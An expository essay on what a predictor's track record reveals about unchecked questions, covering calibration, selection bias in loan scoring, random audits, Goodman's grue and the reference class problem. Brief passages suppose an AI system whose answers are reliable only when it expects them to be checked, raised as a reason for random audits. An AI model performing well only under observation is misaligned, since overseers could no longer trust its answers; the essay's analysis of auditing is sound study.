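# What a predictor's track record can show about questions nobody has checked

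## Why a good record cannot tell the two hypotheses apart

A predictor is anything that answers questions with probabilities, such as a person, a formula or an AI system. People usually judge a predictor by its track record, which is its past answers together with what turned out to be true. They then consult it on questions nobody can answer yet. An excellent record fits two hypotheses equally well: that the predictor is reliable on every question, and that it is reliable only on questions like the ones somebody has checked.

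Philosophers call this situation underdetermination, when the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Statisticians face a similar problem with missing data, and AI safety researchers face underdetermination when they hope to rely on an AI system's answers to questions that no human can verify.

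### Records, calibration and questions outside the record

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats a predictor as a mathematical function that takes a description of the situation (temperature, air pressure) and an event (rain) and returns a number. The event doesn't have to be in the future, as long as the predictor does not have the answer. A weather service is one such predictor, and its track record is its forecasts, each paired with that day's rain-gauge reading.

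The quality at issue is calibration. A predictor is calibrated on a set of questions if, among the statements to which it gives probability p, a share p turn out true. Of 100 days with a 60% forecast, roughly 60 should be wet. (Höltgen prefers a broader definition, on which predictions are calibrated for a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur.)

Calibration matters because people act on forecasts. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet without one causes 3. Höltgen shows that, if the forecasts are calibrated, it is best to carry the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. Now suppose that days with a 10% forecast are in fact wet half the time. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home on those days suffers 1.5 units of annoyance a day on average, rather than the 0.3 they expected. Carrying it would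 have caused only 0.5.

A predictor can be calibrated without being accurate. If it rains on half of all days, a service that forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but nearly useless. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) use this kind of predictor to make the same point. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) describe calibration by comparing the real world with the world that the predictor's probabilities describe. Calibration error measures how well a given class of tests can distinguish the two. A track record's tests cover only the questions that have been checked.

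A question is checked once somebody has compared the prediction with the outcome, such as a forecast of rain with the reading from a rain gauge, and unchecked until then. Medical screening produces many unchecked questions. For example, doctors recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only when the level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, exceeds a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that there is therefore little information on whether men below the threshold have the disease. An uncheckable question is one whose answer nobody can find out, or not in time to matter. For example, a surgeon can estimate the probability that a patient who had an operation would have lived without it, but nobody can ever check whether that estimate was right.

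### One record, two hypotheses

The unrestricted hypothesis is that the predictor is calibrated on all the questions of interest. The restricted hypothesis is that it is calibrated only on questions like those checked. There are many versions of the restricted hypothesis, one for each way the predictor could be miscalibrated on the others. For calculations, we can use the version in which only half of the unchecked statements that the predictor assigns a probability of 80% are true.

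Suppose the record holds 1,000 checked statements to which the predictor gave 80%, and 800 of them came true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the probability of exactly 800 is

C(1000, 800) × 0.8^800 × 0.2^200 ≈ 3.2%,

where C(1000, 800) is the number of ways to pick 800 statements out of 1,000. The figure is small only because 797 or 805 would have been unsurprising too. The restricted hypothesis leads to the same calculation with the same inputs, since all 1,000 statements are checked ones and the two hypotheses agree about those. Its answer is also 3.2%.

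Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has a simple form for two competing hypotheses:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are how much more probable one hypothesis is than the other before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence changes the odds only through this ratio. Here both probabilities are 3.2%, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The record therefore cannot settle a disagreement between someone who began at 9 to 1 in favour of the unrestricted hypothesis and someone who began at even odds. A longer record does not help. If exactly 80,000 of 100,000 statements came true,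 the probability drops to 0.3% on both hypotheses, so the ratio is still 1.

This is no general weakness of track records. Take a different rival, on which the predictor is overconfident everywhere and its 80% statements really come true 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio against this rival is

(0.8/0.7)^800 × (0.2/0.3)^200 ≈ 150 billion.

Even a person who started at a million to one in favour of overconfidence would, after seeing the record, end at about 150,000 to 1 against it. The record is overwhelming evidence about how the predictor does on the kind of question that was checked, but it gives no information about whether the remaining questions are of that kind.

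A record that covers more subjects can also rule out some restricted hypotheses. Suppose the 1,000 statements were all about the weather, and the 10% prior probability on restricted hypotheses is split equally among five versions, which locate the failure in medicine, law, economics, politics and uncheckable questions. Good results on a long run of medical and legal questions would all but eliminate two of the five, raising the odds for the unrestricted hypothesis from 9 to 1 (90% against 10%) to about 15 to 1 (90% against 6%). The other three versions would remain as probable relative to the unrestricted hypothesis as they were at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same pattern in curve fitting, where each new data point eliminates infinitely many curves but infinitely many still pass through all the points.

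### Failure without deceit

The restricted hypothesis can be true even of a formula, which has no motives and can't behave well just because somebody is watching. Suppose a bank uses a formula to score loan applicants for the risk of default, lends to those who score well and then sees who repays. Its lending policy determines which predictions get checked, because the bank never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing the formula on accepted applicants will overstate its performance, because the formula itself picked them out as the least risky.

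Data from Kreditech, a German lender, suggest how much accepted and rejected applicants can differ. The company had granted 1,967 loans without any scoring, and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) puts their default rate at 1.7 times the rate among accepted applicants. Among the other applicants, the scoring formula accepted about 69%. If it would have accepted the same share of the unscored group, and those people defaulted at the usual rate for accepted applicants, then the would-be rejects must have defaulted at roughly three times that rate. The applicants whose forecasts were checked therefore came from a different population than the rejected ones, and good results on the first group are a weak reason to expect good results on the second. This doesn't show that the formula was miscalibrated, since a good formula would have forecast such a difference.

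Whether the bank can correct for the difference using only the data it has depends on how the gaps arose. If it rejected people purely on attributes in their files, then accepted and rejected applicants with the same attributes should repay alike, and the record carries over wherever the bank accepted at least some such applicants. If loan officers also acted on something outside the file, such as a court judgment against the applicant, the record may mislead. Kozodoi and colleagues note that it is difficult in practice to know which situation one is in, because the unobserved factors cannot be inspected. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) shows that when a benign and a non-benign account of the gaps imply the same observed data, no test on that data can distinguish them.

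Philosophers have already discussed a more general form of the restricted hypothesis. André Kukla suggested in 1996 that every theory T has a rival in which the world behaves according to T when observed and in some incompatible way otherwise. Kyle Stanford, reviewing the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that this is no better than Descartes's evil demon, because it threatens every belief equally and so is no special problem for any particular one. Philip Kitcher has likewise asked to see a serious rival before he gives up any confidence in a theory.

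These replies seem right about Kukla's rival hypothesis. They are much weaker against the rival in the bank case, which has an ordinary mechanism behind it. A known process selects which cases the bank will check, using features connected with the answer.

### What a random audit adds

The unscored loans also suggest a remedy, which is to check a random sample of the unchecked questions. Suppose somebody randomly draws ten unchecked statements that the predictor gave a probability of 80%, checks them, and finds that eight are true. The table gives the probability of this result under several hypotheses, next to the probability of the original record.

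| Hypothesis | 800 of 1,000 checked statements true | 8 of 10 audited statements true |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated everywhere | 3.2% | 30% |
| Calibrated on checked questions; 50% of the rest true | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Calibrated on checked questions; 75% of the rest true | 3.2% | 28% |
| Overconfident everywhere; 70% true | about 2 in 10 trillion | 23% |
| Calibrated on whatever anyone opens | 3.2% | 30% |

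The likelihood ratio is now 30 to 4.4, or about 7 to 1, against the restricted hypothesis with a 50% share. Prior odds of 9 to 1 against it become about 62 to 1. Ten random draws have shifted the odds, which 100,000 further checks of the old kind could not do. If only five of the ten had been true, the likelihood ratio would have been about 9 to 1 in favour of the restricted hypothesis, leaving the two hypotheses nearly level.

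Ten draws, however, provide little evidence against the version on which 75% of the unchecked statements are true. If audited statements keep coming true at a rate of 80%, it takes around 275 of them for the evidence to count 7 to 1 against that version. Ten draws can also miss rare failures. If the predictor goes wrong on only one unchecked question in a hundred, about 90% of ten-question audits will include none of the questions it gets wrong.

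Höltgen proves a general result behind such audits, that most large samples resemble the population they come from. If a predictor's average calibration error over a whole population of questions is 0.2, at most about 10% of all possible samples of 200 questions would show an error below 0.05. For samples of 500, the bound is 0.4%. But the theorem is about all possible samples, so it cannot guarantee that the sample in hand is typical. Höltgen therefore says that using it depends on whether there is reason to believe the sample is unbiased.

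The philosophers Donald Williams and David Stove thought that the resemblance between samples and populations could by itself justify induction. Critics answered that the argument works only for a randomly drawn sample. Henderson reports in *The Problem of Induction* that defenders think we need not know the draw was random, so long as we have no reason to think it favoured certain cases. This dispute makes little difference for most track records, because we usually do have such a reason. People check what is easy to check, or what their own decisions happened to bring to light.

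An audit cannot test predictions on uncheckable questions. A draw may land on one, but there is no answer to compare with the prediction, so the question is in effect excluded from the sample. The hypothesis that the predictor is calibrated on all checkable questions and no others therefore gives every possible audit result the same probability as the unrestricted hypothesis does, and the likelihood ratio is again 1. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin have argued that the boundary of the observable moves as instruments improve, so two scientific theories that fit the evidence equally well today may not do so later. This is a fair point about questions that are merely hard to check, but it is little help to someone who has to act before the instrument exists.

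One kind of test works even on uncheckable questions, because it doesn't require knowing the answers. The tester asks the predictor separately for the probabilities of a statement and its negation, and checks whether they add up to 1. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) cites a case in which they added up to 1.19. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the total is 0.19 too high whichever one it is. The test can refute some restricted hypotheses, but passing it cannot establish the unrestricted one, because perfectly coherent answers can have nothing to do with the truth.

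The hypothesis in the last row of the table survives for a different reason. On that hypothesis, the predictor is calibrated on whatever questions anyone happens to open and wrong about all those that stay closed. No audit result could count against it in comparison with the unrestricted hypothesis, because opening a question makes it one of those on which the predictor is calibrated. But the hypothesis requires a strange coincidence if the predictor has to commit to all its answers before a random number decides which ones to open. The errors would have to fall on the answers that the later draw leaves closed. If half of the closed statements are false, a random ten will include eight or more true ones only about 5% of the time. Something would have to connect the errors with the draw, say because the predictor can foresee it or somebody has rigged it. The audit cannot exclude such hypotheses,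 though one may reasonably do so by giving them a very low prior.

### Hume's argument and a narrower problem

This may look like a special case of an old doubt about learning from experience. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume gives the example of someone who has been nourished by bread in the past and expects the next loaf to nourish them too. He asks what reasoning leads from the past experience to the expectation, and his argument has four steps.

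1. Past experience gives direct information only about the objects and the period it covered. To reach the next loaf one has to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. Logic cannot prove this assumption. There is no contradiction in the idea that the course of nature changes, or that something which looks like bread has a different effect.
3. Experience cannot prove it either. To argue that the assumption has always worked, and will therefore go on working, is to rely on the assumption. Hume calls this "going in a circle".
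4. These are the only two kinds of argument there are, so no argument supports the step. People take it out of custom or habit.

The argument applies directly to predictors. A predictor could, without contradiction, be right 800 times in 1,000 and then fail on everything else. Pointing out that good records have proved trustworthy in the past doesn't help, because somebody checked every one of those cases.

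The problem with track records is narrower than Hume's problem of induction, and it remains even for someone who fully accepts induction. They may use the rule that Laplace derived for drawing balls from an urn, which gives the next trial a 79.9% chance of success (801/1002) after 800 successes in 1,000 trials. But the rule applies only if the next ball comes from the same urn. The two hypotheses differ on whether unchecked questions come from the same urn as the checked ones.

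The 1,000 results fit both the pattern "the predictor is calibrated" and the pattern "the predictor is calibrated on questions like those checked". Being willing to extend patterns does not settle which of the two to extend. Nelson Goodman made this problem famous with an invented colour word, "grue", and forecasters face it whenever they choose a reference class, the group of past cases whose frequency they use to judge a new one. Hume came close to it when he remarked that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same.

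Some philosophers think there is a general reason to prefer the wider pattern. John Foster, whom Henderson quotes, finds a law of nature that holds only for a particular period "more mysterious" than one that holds at all times. This argument has some appeal for laws of nature, but it is much less convincing for a scoring formula that a bank has fitted to its accepted applicants, because the way the bank built the formula already explains why it might be accurate only for them.

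## Goodman's emeralds: which patterns may be projected

Nelson Goodman called a property projectible if its past instances support expecting it in new cases. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he used the word "grue" to show that some properties are not projectible, and that it is hard to say why. His example has the same structure as the problem with track records, so a solution to his puzzle about emeralds might also work for predictors.

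### The same emeralds, two predictions

The word "grue" applies "to all things examined before t just in case they are green" and "to other things just in case they are blue", where t is a particular time and "just in case" means "if and only if". An emerald is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does, so it doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

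Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, sets out the trouble this causes for ordinary induction. Let t be some time next year.

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. All those examinations took place before t, so every one of those emeralds is also grue.
3. Ordinary induction tells us that if we have observed many Fs and all of them were G, we may provisionally conclude that all Fs are G.
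4. If G is "green", the conclusion is that all emeralds are green. If G is "grue", the conclusion is that all emeralds are grue.
5. The two conclusions conflict over any emerald that somebody first examines after t. On the first it will be green, and on the second it will be blue.

(Emeralds are really green by definition, since the word means green beryl. Roberts ignores this for the sake of tradition.)

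We can apply this to a predictor by replacing emeralds with batches of 1,000 statements to which the predictor gave 80%. We use batches because calibration is a property of groups of statements. A batch is calibrated if about 800 of its statements are true. Call a batch "calibrated-if-checked" if either somebody has checked it and about 800 of its statements are true, or nobody has checked it and about 500 are true. Every batch in the track record has both properties. We would expect about 800 true statements in the next unchecked batch if we project the first property, but about 500 if we project the second.

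*A pragmatic justification for predictive methods* (Huegerich, 2025) offers a practical justification for expecting a predictive method to do as well in the future as it did in the past. This doesn't help us tell whether a predictor is calibrated on all questions or only on those somebody checks, because either kind will have the same excellent record next year if it performs as it has before.

The track record is equally probable on both hypotheses, so a reply to Goodman can help only by giving a reason to start with unequal odds. For emeralds, nearly everyone starts with enormous odds against grue. For predictors, the starting odds make a practical difference. At 9 to 1 in favour of the unrestricted hypothesis, we should expect 77% of the unchecked statements given 80% to be true (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%). At even odds the figure is 65%, and at a billion to one it is almost exactly 80%. The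 replies to Goodman are meant to justify odds like a billion to one for emeralds, but they may not justify such odds for predictors.

### Is grue just an artificial word?

Most people at first think grue is a trick, because its definition mentions a date and the meaning of "green" does not. Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green.

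| Emerald | Our word | Goodman's word |
|---|---|---|
| Green, examined before t | green | grue |
| Blue, examined before t | blue | bleen |
| Green, not examined before t | green | bleen |
| Blue, not examined before t | blue | grue |

Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to mention a date to define green, which would mean "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". The same kind of redefinition works for predictors. A batch is "reversed" if somebody has checked it and about 500 of its statements are true, or if nobody has checked it and about 800 are. "Calibrated" can then be defined as "checked and calibrated-if-checked, or unchecked and reversed".

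Richard Swinburne, developing an idea of Rudolf Carnap's, gave priority to properties that we can recognise without knowing how a thing is related to a particular time, place, object or event. We can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but we need the date to tell whether it is grue. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, object that this test excludes too much. "Born in France" refers to a particular place, yet a random sample of a group is a good basis for estimating how many of its members were born there.

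Swinburne's condition also excludes too little, and this matters more for predictors. The restricted hypothesis need not mention checking or dates. For example, the hypothesis may be that the predictor is calibrated about the weather but not about contract law. Anyone can tell a question about rain from one about contracts without knowing whether or when it was checked. If the checked questions are all about rain, this hypothesis fits the record as well as the unrestricted one, and nothing in its wording is artificial.

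### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's own solution was to look at the history of our predictions. A word is entrenched if people have often used it, or another word for the same things, to project past experience onto new cases. Goodman held that when two equally well-supported hypotheses conflict, we should project the one with the better-entrenched word. People have projected "green" for thousands of years and have never projected "grue".

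Critics find it unsatisfying that a word's past use should decide what we expect of emeralds. Predictors raise a further difficulty, because people have long projected both "reliable" and the narrower "reliable in her own field", so past use supports either one. For example, few people who trust a doctor's diagnosis take her advice on shares.

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine proposed that a projectible word is one that picks out all and only the things of some kind, where things of a kind resemble one another. Green emeralds resemble one another, while grue ones are a mixture of green stones and blue stones. Quine used evolution to explain why our sense of resemblance is useful. Creatures whose sense of it led them to bad predictions tended to die before they could reproduce. He also thought science gradually replaces this inborn sense with better classifications.

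The statements a predictor rates at 80% probably do not all belong to one kind. A forecast of rain in Leeds and a forecast that a court will uphold a contract may have nothing in common except the number. Forecasts of rain on successive days have much more in common, because the same model produces them from the same sort of data. Quine's proposal therefore gives some support for projecting calibration within a subject, but little for projecting it from one subject to another. The evolutionary argument does not help here, since our ancestors had no occasion to learn which unchecked answers to trust.

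Thorn and Schurz also give natural properties a role, though a more limited one. They argue that natural properties are a more reliable basis for projection when the sample is small. But on their account one can project even very unnatural properties under the right conditions, so how the sample was obtained matters more than the choice of word.

### Jackson's question about unexamined emeralds

Frank Jackson proposed in 1975 that we ask what the emeralds would have been like if nobody had observed them. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, explains the idea with t set to the present, so that a thing is grue if it is green and observed or blue and unobserved. An emerald that somebody has observed to be green would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue, because an unobserved green stone is not grue. Jackson's rule is that we may not project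 a property that the observed cases would have lacked if nobody had observed them.

Applied to a predictor, Jackson's reply turns a puzzle about words into a question about whether the predictor's answers would have been as reliable if nobody had been going to check them. The rule has no definite result until we answer that question. Take a checked batch with 800 true statements. If the answers would have been just as good with nobody checking, the batch would still have been calibrated but would not have been calibrated-if-checked, so we may project only "calibrated". If only about 500 of the statements would have been true, the batch would not have been calibrated, and the rule forbids us to project "calibrated".

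The main objection to Jackson's reply is that people who project grue can use it against us. They can claim that an observed green emerald would have been blue if nobody had observed it, and so would still have been grue. Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that any attempt to show they are wrong begs the question. Warren answers that they disagree with us about how the world works, as well as about which word to project. Our view that emeralds keep their colour when nobody observes them comes from a general theory of nature, which we accept because it explains a great deal. We may rely on that theory when somebody introduces a new word.

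Chris Dorst has a more radical version of the objection. Philosophers commonly interpret "if nobody had observed this stone, it would have been green" as a claim about the possible worlds most similar to ours in which nobody observed it. Dorst suggests that a grue-speaker would count a world where the unobserved stone is blue as more similar to ours than one where it is green. Warren replies that such a person no longer means what we mean by "would", so the disagreement is only verbal.

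Warren's defence seems right for emeralds, but it depends on having a good theory of the thing in question. We have one for a simple scoring formula, which gives the same file the same score whether or not the bank later finds out who repaid. We know less about a human forecaster, who may take more care over questions that will count towards her score. For an AI system whose workings nobody understands, there may be no established theory. Someone who suspects that its answers would have been worse if nobody was going to check them is making an ordinary causal claim, not misusing the word "would".

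The question is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody was going to check this one answer, or that nobody had ever checked answers of this kind. A forecaster's estimate of tomorrow's rain might be no worse if the gauge broke overnight, but it might be much worse if no gauge had ever existed, because she could not have learned from her mistakes. We learn more about uncheckable questions from the second reading, because nobody has been able to correct her on questions of those kinds.

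Thorn and Schurz accept that something like Jackson's condition is necessary, but they show that it is not sufficient, because other bad projections also satisfy it. For example, each emerald in the sample could be described in such detail that no other stone fits the description. Every emerald in the sample then has the property of either fitting one of these descriptions or being blue, and would have had it unobserved. But projecting this property onto the other emeralds leads us to expect them all to be blue, because none of them fits a description. Similarly, a predictor that has memorised good probabilities for exactly the 1,000 questions in its record would have given the same answers with nobody checking, but it may be useless on the next question.

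Thorn and Schurz therefore combine two conditions. The first is random sampling, which means that every group of a given size has the same chance of becoming the sample. They call the second "domain stability": roughly, things must have the same intrinsic properties whichever of them end up in the sample. A small calculation shows how the two conditions together separate green from grue. Out of 1,000 emeralds, 600 green and 400 blue, somebody draws 100 at random. About 60 of those will be green, and about 60% of the other 900 will be green too. The 60 green stones in the sample are also grue, but outside the sample the grue stones are the blue ones, which make up only about 40%. The frequency of green carries over to the rest and the frequency of grue does not. (It would do so only if the colours happened to be evenly split.)

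These conditions correspond to the two parts of a good audit. Drawing questions at random satisfies the first, and making the predictor commit to its answers before the draw helps satisfy the second. An ordinary track record usually fails the first condition, even when the answer to Jackson's question is clearly yes.

### Two proposals from 2025

Philosophers still disagree about the riddle. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, tries to defend the idea that we should prefer the simpler hypothesis, even though simplicity seems to depend on language. If we define a new symbol Ξ suitably, we can write any theory, however complicated, as Ξ = 0. The word "grue" similarly lets us state a complicated hypothesis in a simple form.

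Scorzato's remedy is to consider only formulations built from quantities we can measure directly. A single direct measurement gives one value with one unbroken margin of error. A thermometer may show 20 ± 1 °C, but no single reading shows "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C". Suppose we observe that a newly found emerald is green very close to t, and our clock may be a minute out. The result is a single region in terms of colour and time, green at about t. It splits in two when described in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if the true time was just before t and bleen if it was just after. We therefore have to work out whether a stone is grue from its colour and the time. A theory about grue has to include instructions for doing so, which makes it more complex than "all emeralds are green".

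This gives a reason for treating the two words differently that does not depend on which language came first. But in a later version of the paper, Scorzato stresses that the riddle is about why we regard some conjectures as legitimate, and that we may have to accept having no justification for thinking they will come true. People who rely on a predictor need to know whether its answers will be right. The proposal also gives little reason to reject the restricted hypothesis when it divides statements by subject. "80% of the weather statements and 50% of the legal ones are true" involves only things we can count, with no split measurements. It is only a clause longer than "80% of all the statements are true", and the extra length may matter little if there is some reason to expect the difference.

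*What Makes a Prediction Arbitrary?* (2025) takes a different approach and proposes a formal test for arbitrariness. Two friends go birdwatching, and one predicts that they will see a black kite if and only if Senegal win a football match. They see a black kite and Senegal win. The prediction was correct, but it was arbitrary, because the evidence for the kite has nothing to do with the evidence for the football result. In general, a prediction of the form "P if and only if Q" is arbitrary if some of our evidence establishes P without establishing Q, and some establishes Q without establishing P.

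"All emeralds are grue" implies that there is a green emerald if and only if there is an emerald examined before t. This prediction is arbitrary because we can establish each half separately. A stone's look is enough to show that there is a green emerald, and its shape and a calendar are enough to show that there is an emerald examined before t. "All emeralds are green" implies that there is a grue emerald if and only if there is an emerald examined before t. This prediction is not arbitrary, because we normally can't establish that a stone is grue without establishing the date.

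The word "normally" points to a weakness. Thorn and Schurz describe a woman, Tamara, with a sensor that detects whether things are grue. She examines some emeralds without knowing the date, and the sensor classifies them all as grue. When she later learns that she examined them before t, she works out that they are green. She should surely expect other emeralds to be green, as we do. Thorn and Schurz use the case against an earlier proposal by Wolfgang Freitag, but it seems to cause the same trouble here. Tamara can establish that a stone is grue without the date but needs the date to establish that it is green, so for her the green hypothesis makes the arbitrary prediction.

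The test has an unexpected result for predictors. The hypothesis that every batch is calibrated-if-checked predicts that there is a calibrated batch if and only if there is a checked one. We can see that a stone is green without looking at a calendar, but we cannot find out that a batch is calibrated without checking it. Any evidence that there is a calibrated batch is therefore also evidence that there is a checked one, so the prediction is not arbitrary.

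The version about subjects does make an arbitrary prediction if the record contains only weather forecasts, but so do some good hypotheses. If the only evidence is a single one-metre pendulum that swings once a second, for example, it is arbitrary to claim that pendulums swing once a second if and only if they are one metre long. *What Makes a Prediction Arbitrary?* responds that this claim is plausible because of what we know about other pendulums. Similarly, a record of weather forecasts does not by itself support the claim that the predictor fails on law. But anyone relying on the predictor's legal answers needs that claim to be false, and the lack of support for it is no reason to think it is.

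### Where the comparison with emeralds breaks down

Warren quotes a distinction that John Moreland drew in 1976 between asking whether to project a hypothesis and asking whether anyone would propose it as an explanation in the first place. We dismiss grue because we know of nothing that would make the colour of emeralds depend on when somebody examines them. Moreland thought that in other circumstances we might project it. If the owners of a mine were going to finish the upper seam at time t and then start on the lower one, and geologists expected the two seams to contain different minerals, it would be reasonable to consider "green if dug up before t, otherwise blue".

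Track records often resemble this mine. People tend to check questions whose answers arrive soon or take little effort to find, and these may also be easier to answer. The checked questions come from some subjects far more than others, because rainfall, for example, is easier to measure than the effects of a policy nobody adopted. The predictor also got feedback only on the checked questions, so it had a chance to correct its errors only on those. As with the bank's loans, any of these differences could make a predictor less reliable on the unchecked questions.

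In such cases the unrestricted hypothesis may be the one that resembles Goodman's inventions. He also coined the word "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far has been green, but nobody concludes that next year's roses will be green. If all of a predictor's checked questions are about the weather and all its unchecked ones are about law, then "the questions this predictor answers" is a similar mixture. Someone who knew nothing about either subject might reasonably expect success to carry over, but most of us know that skill in one field is often a poor guide to skill in another.

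Roberts, who builds on Donald Williams's defence of induction, illustrates when we may treat a case as typical. We can reasonably expect a cat we meet in the street to like a scratch behind the ears, but not in a neighbourhood known for taking in disturbed cats. Similarly, if we know that a question went unchecked because it was too hard to settle, we have a reason not to treat it as typical.

How contrived the restricted hypothesis is therefore depends on why the questions went unchecked. If a rain gauge is out for a week because its battery died, nobody can check that week's forecasts, but we have no reason to expect them to be worse than the others. Supposing that they were worse would be nearly as contrived as grue. If a storm broke the gauge, the unchecked days include the storm, which a forecaster who is good on ordinary days may well have predicted wrongly.

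## One forecaster's record sorted by subject and by time span

A hypothetical forecaster has made predictions about economics and war for the last twelve years. She gave a probability of 80% to 1,000 statements that somebody has since checked, and 800 of them were true. She now gives 80% to the statement that India's economy will be larger than that of the United States in 40 years. The obvious way to judge this figure is by how often her similar statements came true, but the result depends on which statements count as similar.

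| Checked statements she rated at 80% | Number | True | Share true | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 1.3 points |
| Economics | 500 | 450 | 90% | 1.3 points |
| War | 500 | 350 | 70% | 2.0 points |
| Within a year | 800 | 660 | 82.5% | 1.3 points |
| More than a year ahead | 200 | 140 | 70% | 3.2 points |
| Economics, more than a year ahead | 30 | 24 | 80% | 7.3 points |
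| Economics, 40 years ahead | 0 | 0 | – | – |

(The standard error measures how far a share typically strays from the underlying rate by chance. For a share p of n cases it is √(p(1 − p)/n).)

The new statement is about economics, where 90% of her past statements came true, but it also looks more than a year ahead, where only 70% did. Of the thirty past statements with both features, 80% came true, but thirty are too few to estimate her underlying rate precisely. If that rate were 90%, she would still get 24 or fewer right about 7% of the time. If it were 70%, she would get 24 or more right about 16% of the time. She has no results for the class that fits best, economic statements about 40 years ahead, because she hasn't been forecasting long enough.

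### Choosing the past cases

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), using the example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Suppose we want the probability that Smith will live to sixty-one. Fifty-year-old Englishmen survive at one rate and people with tuberculosis at another, and he belongs to both groups. Venn observed that everything has an indefinite number of properties and therefore belongs to an indefinite number of classes.

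The different classes can give wildly different results. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are former boy scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The probability that he got in without paying is 99% if we go by all the spectators, 10% if we go by the scouts and 33% if we go by the Canadians. (Taken literally, the numbers give the answer away. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred.)

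In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we can compile reliable statistics. If 30 cases are enough, this rule gives 80% for the statement about India. But if we want a standard error below 5 points, we need about 64 cases at an 80% rate, so we have to use a wider class. The two candidates are economics, which gives 90%, and "more than a year ahead", which gives 70%. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower in Reichenbach's sense.

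A closer look at the record sometimes helps to choose between two such classes. Of her 200 longer-range statements, 170 were about war. Her record on war is nearly the same at both ranges, with 234 of 330 statements (71%) correct for spans within a year and 116 of 170 (68%) for longer ones. The 70% for all longer-range statements therefore mostly reflects her record on war, so it is a poor guide to a statement about India's economy. On economics, 91% of her statements were correct for spans within a year and 80% for longer ones. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

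The choice is between a few relevant cases and many that are mostly less relevant. Suppose we want to estimate how often her economic statements more than a year ahead come true. The 30 cases are all of this kind, but the share that came true is typically about 7 points off by chance. Chance hardly affects the share for all 500 economic cases, but most of those are about the near future. The 500 cases give the better estimate if the overall economic rate is within about 7 points of the one we want, and otherwise the 30 cases do. To choose, we would have to know roughly how far apart the two rates are, which is what we hoped to learn from the 30 cases.

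This trade-off is worst for uncheckable questions. Their class has no data however long the record is, so Reichenbach's rule always requires us to use a wider class, where all the known outcomes come from checkable questions. The resulting number is right only if uncheckable questions resemble checkable ones, which is false under the restricted hypothesis.

### Hájek's argument

Frequentists must choose a class of cases because they define a probability as a share of the cases in some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other views of probability face versions of the same problem.

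- On the classical view, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so we have to decide what to count as the possible cases.
- On the propensity view, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and we have to decide which features define the set-up. The set-up behind the India forecast might be "this forecaster judging an economy" or "anyone looking 40 years ahead".
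- On the subjectivist view, a probability is somebody's degree of belief. If beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, no class is needed, but any number from 0 to 100% is then acceptable for India. If they also have to match known frequencies, we have to say which frequencies.

Hájek admits that some versions of these views escape the problem, but he calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their actions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies his argument to a proposal that we interpret probabilities about individuals as degrees of belief instead of propensities. This change does not settle which facts about the world ought to constrain those beliefs.

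Hájek's own solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. "90% given that it is about economics" and "70% given that it is more than a year ahead" can both be true, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. This removes the contradiction, but he concedes that it leaves a practical problem, since someone investing for their grandchildren still has to act on one of the two numbers.

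### The same problem in the theory of knowledge

Philosophers who study knowledge ran into the same difficulty when they asked what makes a belief justified. According to reliabilism, a theory that Alvin Goldman put forward in the 1970s, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. The same idea seems to be behind trusting someone with a good track record.

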